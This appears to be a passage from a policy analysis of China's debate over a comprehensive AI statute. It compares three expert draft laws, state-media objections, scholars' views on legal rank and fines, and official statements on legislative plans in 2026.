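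### China's argument over a general law

The remaining approach is to put a few lasting principles in a statute and leave the details to regulations and technical standards. China has been debating this approach for more than three years, starting with drafts that scholars wrote and published themselves.

A group led by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences released a model law in August 2023, and DigiChina (2023) published a translation. A group led by Zhang Linghan of the China University of Political Science and Law wrote the second draft, which CSET translated as Zhang and Yang's *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China*. Scholars at Nanjing University published the third, the "AI Basic Law 1.0", on 9 April 2026. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* compares the first two, and AI Safety in China describes the third.

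| Draft | Length | Main features |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Academy of Social Sciences | About 30 pages | A dedicated AI regulator, licences for high-risk activities, and separate duties for foundation models |
| University of Political Science and Law | About 30 pages | Duties graded by risk, stricter governance of advanced systems, and rules on who is liable for misuse |
| Nanjing University | 13 pages | Principles, bans, a list of high-risk activities and rights for affected people, with detail left to later rules |

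Chen Kun, the lead author of the Nanjing draft, had argued in 2025 for four parallel laws: a basic law and separate statutes on risk, promoting innovation and the public sector's use of AI. The Nanjing text is deliberately short because it is the first of the four, but it still sets different obligations for developers, providers, deployers and users, which the Interim Measures did not clearly separate.

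Although it is general, it still uses old categories. Its list of high-risk activities includes systems capable of "automated decision-making", which would help to cover agents, but the same sentence repeats the CAC's old test of "social mobilization".

Two articles in state media that month opposed a unified national law. One said that conditions were "not ripe", and the other said that a systematic AI law was "not advisable" because it would be too rigid for such a fast-changing technology. *We don't know enough yet about AI to regulate it* (Edesess, 2026), a column in China Daily's Hong Kong edition, went further, quoting an Alibaba policy official who described the problem as "common ignorance". Scholars at Fudan University (2026) argued instead for moving fast in small steps.

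The objection about rigidity is fair if the law contains technical detail. It applies less to 13 pages of principles, since a duty to keep a system under human control won't go out of date when models improve. But with a law this short, a company can't tell what the principles require of it until ministries write the detailed rules. The officials who write those rules will make most of the important decisions, with less public attention than a legislature gets.

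In Europe, where the law leaves details to standards, late standards contributed to the delay of duties for high-risk AI systems. China has been quicker, but its content standard, which AI companies helped to draft, does not cover loss of control. Leaving details to standards solves the problem of speed only if the standards body is asked to address the right risks and has people who understand them.

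In an interview excerpted in China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026), Zhi and Dai Xin, the deputy dean of Peking University's law school, take a middle position, favouring targeted rules first and a comprehensive law when the conditions exist. In the fuller Chinese text, Zhi lists three conditions: lawmakers must understand how AI develops, how industries use it, and how the present rules work in practice. Meeting the third is largely a matter of effort, but the first may never be met while the technology keeps changing, so a government that took it literally could wait indefinitely.

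Zhi also proposes that China move algorithm filing and security assessment from ministry rules into higher-ranking law over the next three to five years. Giving these requirements higher legal rank may be the most practical reason for having a statute, because ministry rules are weak in China. The State Council, China's cabinet, caps the fines they can set, which is why the fines for companion chatbots are so small. Zeng Lin, a lawyer interviewed by *Procuratorate Daily* (2026), notes that courts can cite the Interim Measures when they assess a company's duty of care but can't use them as the direct legal basis for deciding a copyright claim.

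A statute could raise the fines, cover models that companies use only internally, and give officials a clear power to suspend a dangerous system, all without predicting what models will look like in 2030. The tests and thresholds do depend on such predictions, so they can stay in standards that TC260 revises each year. Such a law would still limit officials' freedom to improvise, which may be part of why some of them are in no hurry to have one.

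Local governments are also experimenting. The state-run magazine *Outlook* (2026) describes local AI legislation as a way to explore approaches for national rules. In October 2026, scholars at Zhejiang University produced another expert draft. People interviewed by Caixin (2026) said the draft responds to companies' complaints about duplicated compliance work, too many procedures before launch and the burden on small firms.

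China's official signals on AI legislation have moved back and forth. After the wording of the government's legislative plans changed, Zhang Linghan wrote that the approach was evolving, not stalling, and suggested adding AI provisions to laws already under revision, such as the road traffic law, according to AI Safety in China. In April 2026 Wang Hongyu, an official in the national legislature's legal office, described what MLex's *China signals tailored approach to AI law as new risks mount* (2026) calls a tailored approach. In its plan of 11 May, the State Council promised to speed up "comprehensive" legislation for the healthy development of AI. The legislature was more cautious in its own plan, published the same day. According to *Legal Daily*, it asked the relevant bodies to research and draft AI legislation but made its consideration depend on circumstances.

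On 3 November, Wang Ruomeng of the National Development and Reform Commission, China's planning agency, said the country would draw on its experience of AI governance and speed up "foundational, comprehensive" legislation. Wang also promised faster work on separate laws for data, computing power, algorithms and important uses, along with safety standards for the whole life of an AI system (Caixin, 2026). This combination of a central law and narrower ones is closer to Chen's plan than to either of the 30-page drafts, but a planning official's press conference is weak evidence of what a bill would contain.

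It is also weak evidence of when one will appear. The justice minister had promised in March to speed up research on AI legislation, and the planning agency had said on 31 July that it would speed up the AI law.
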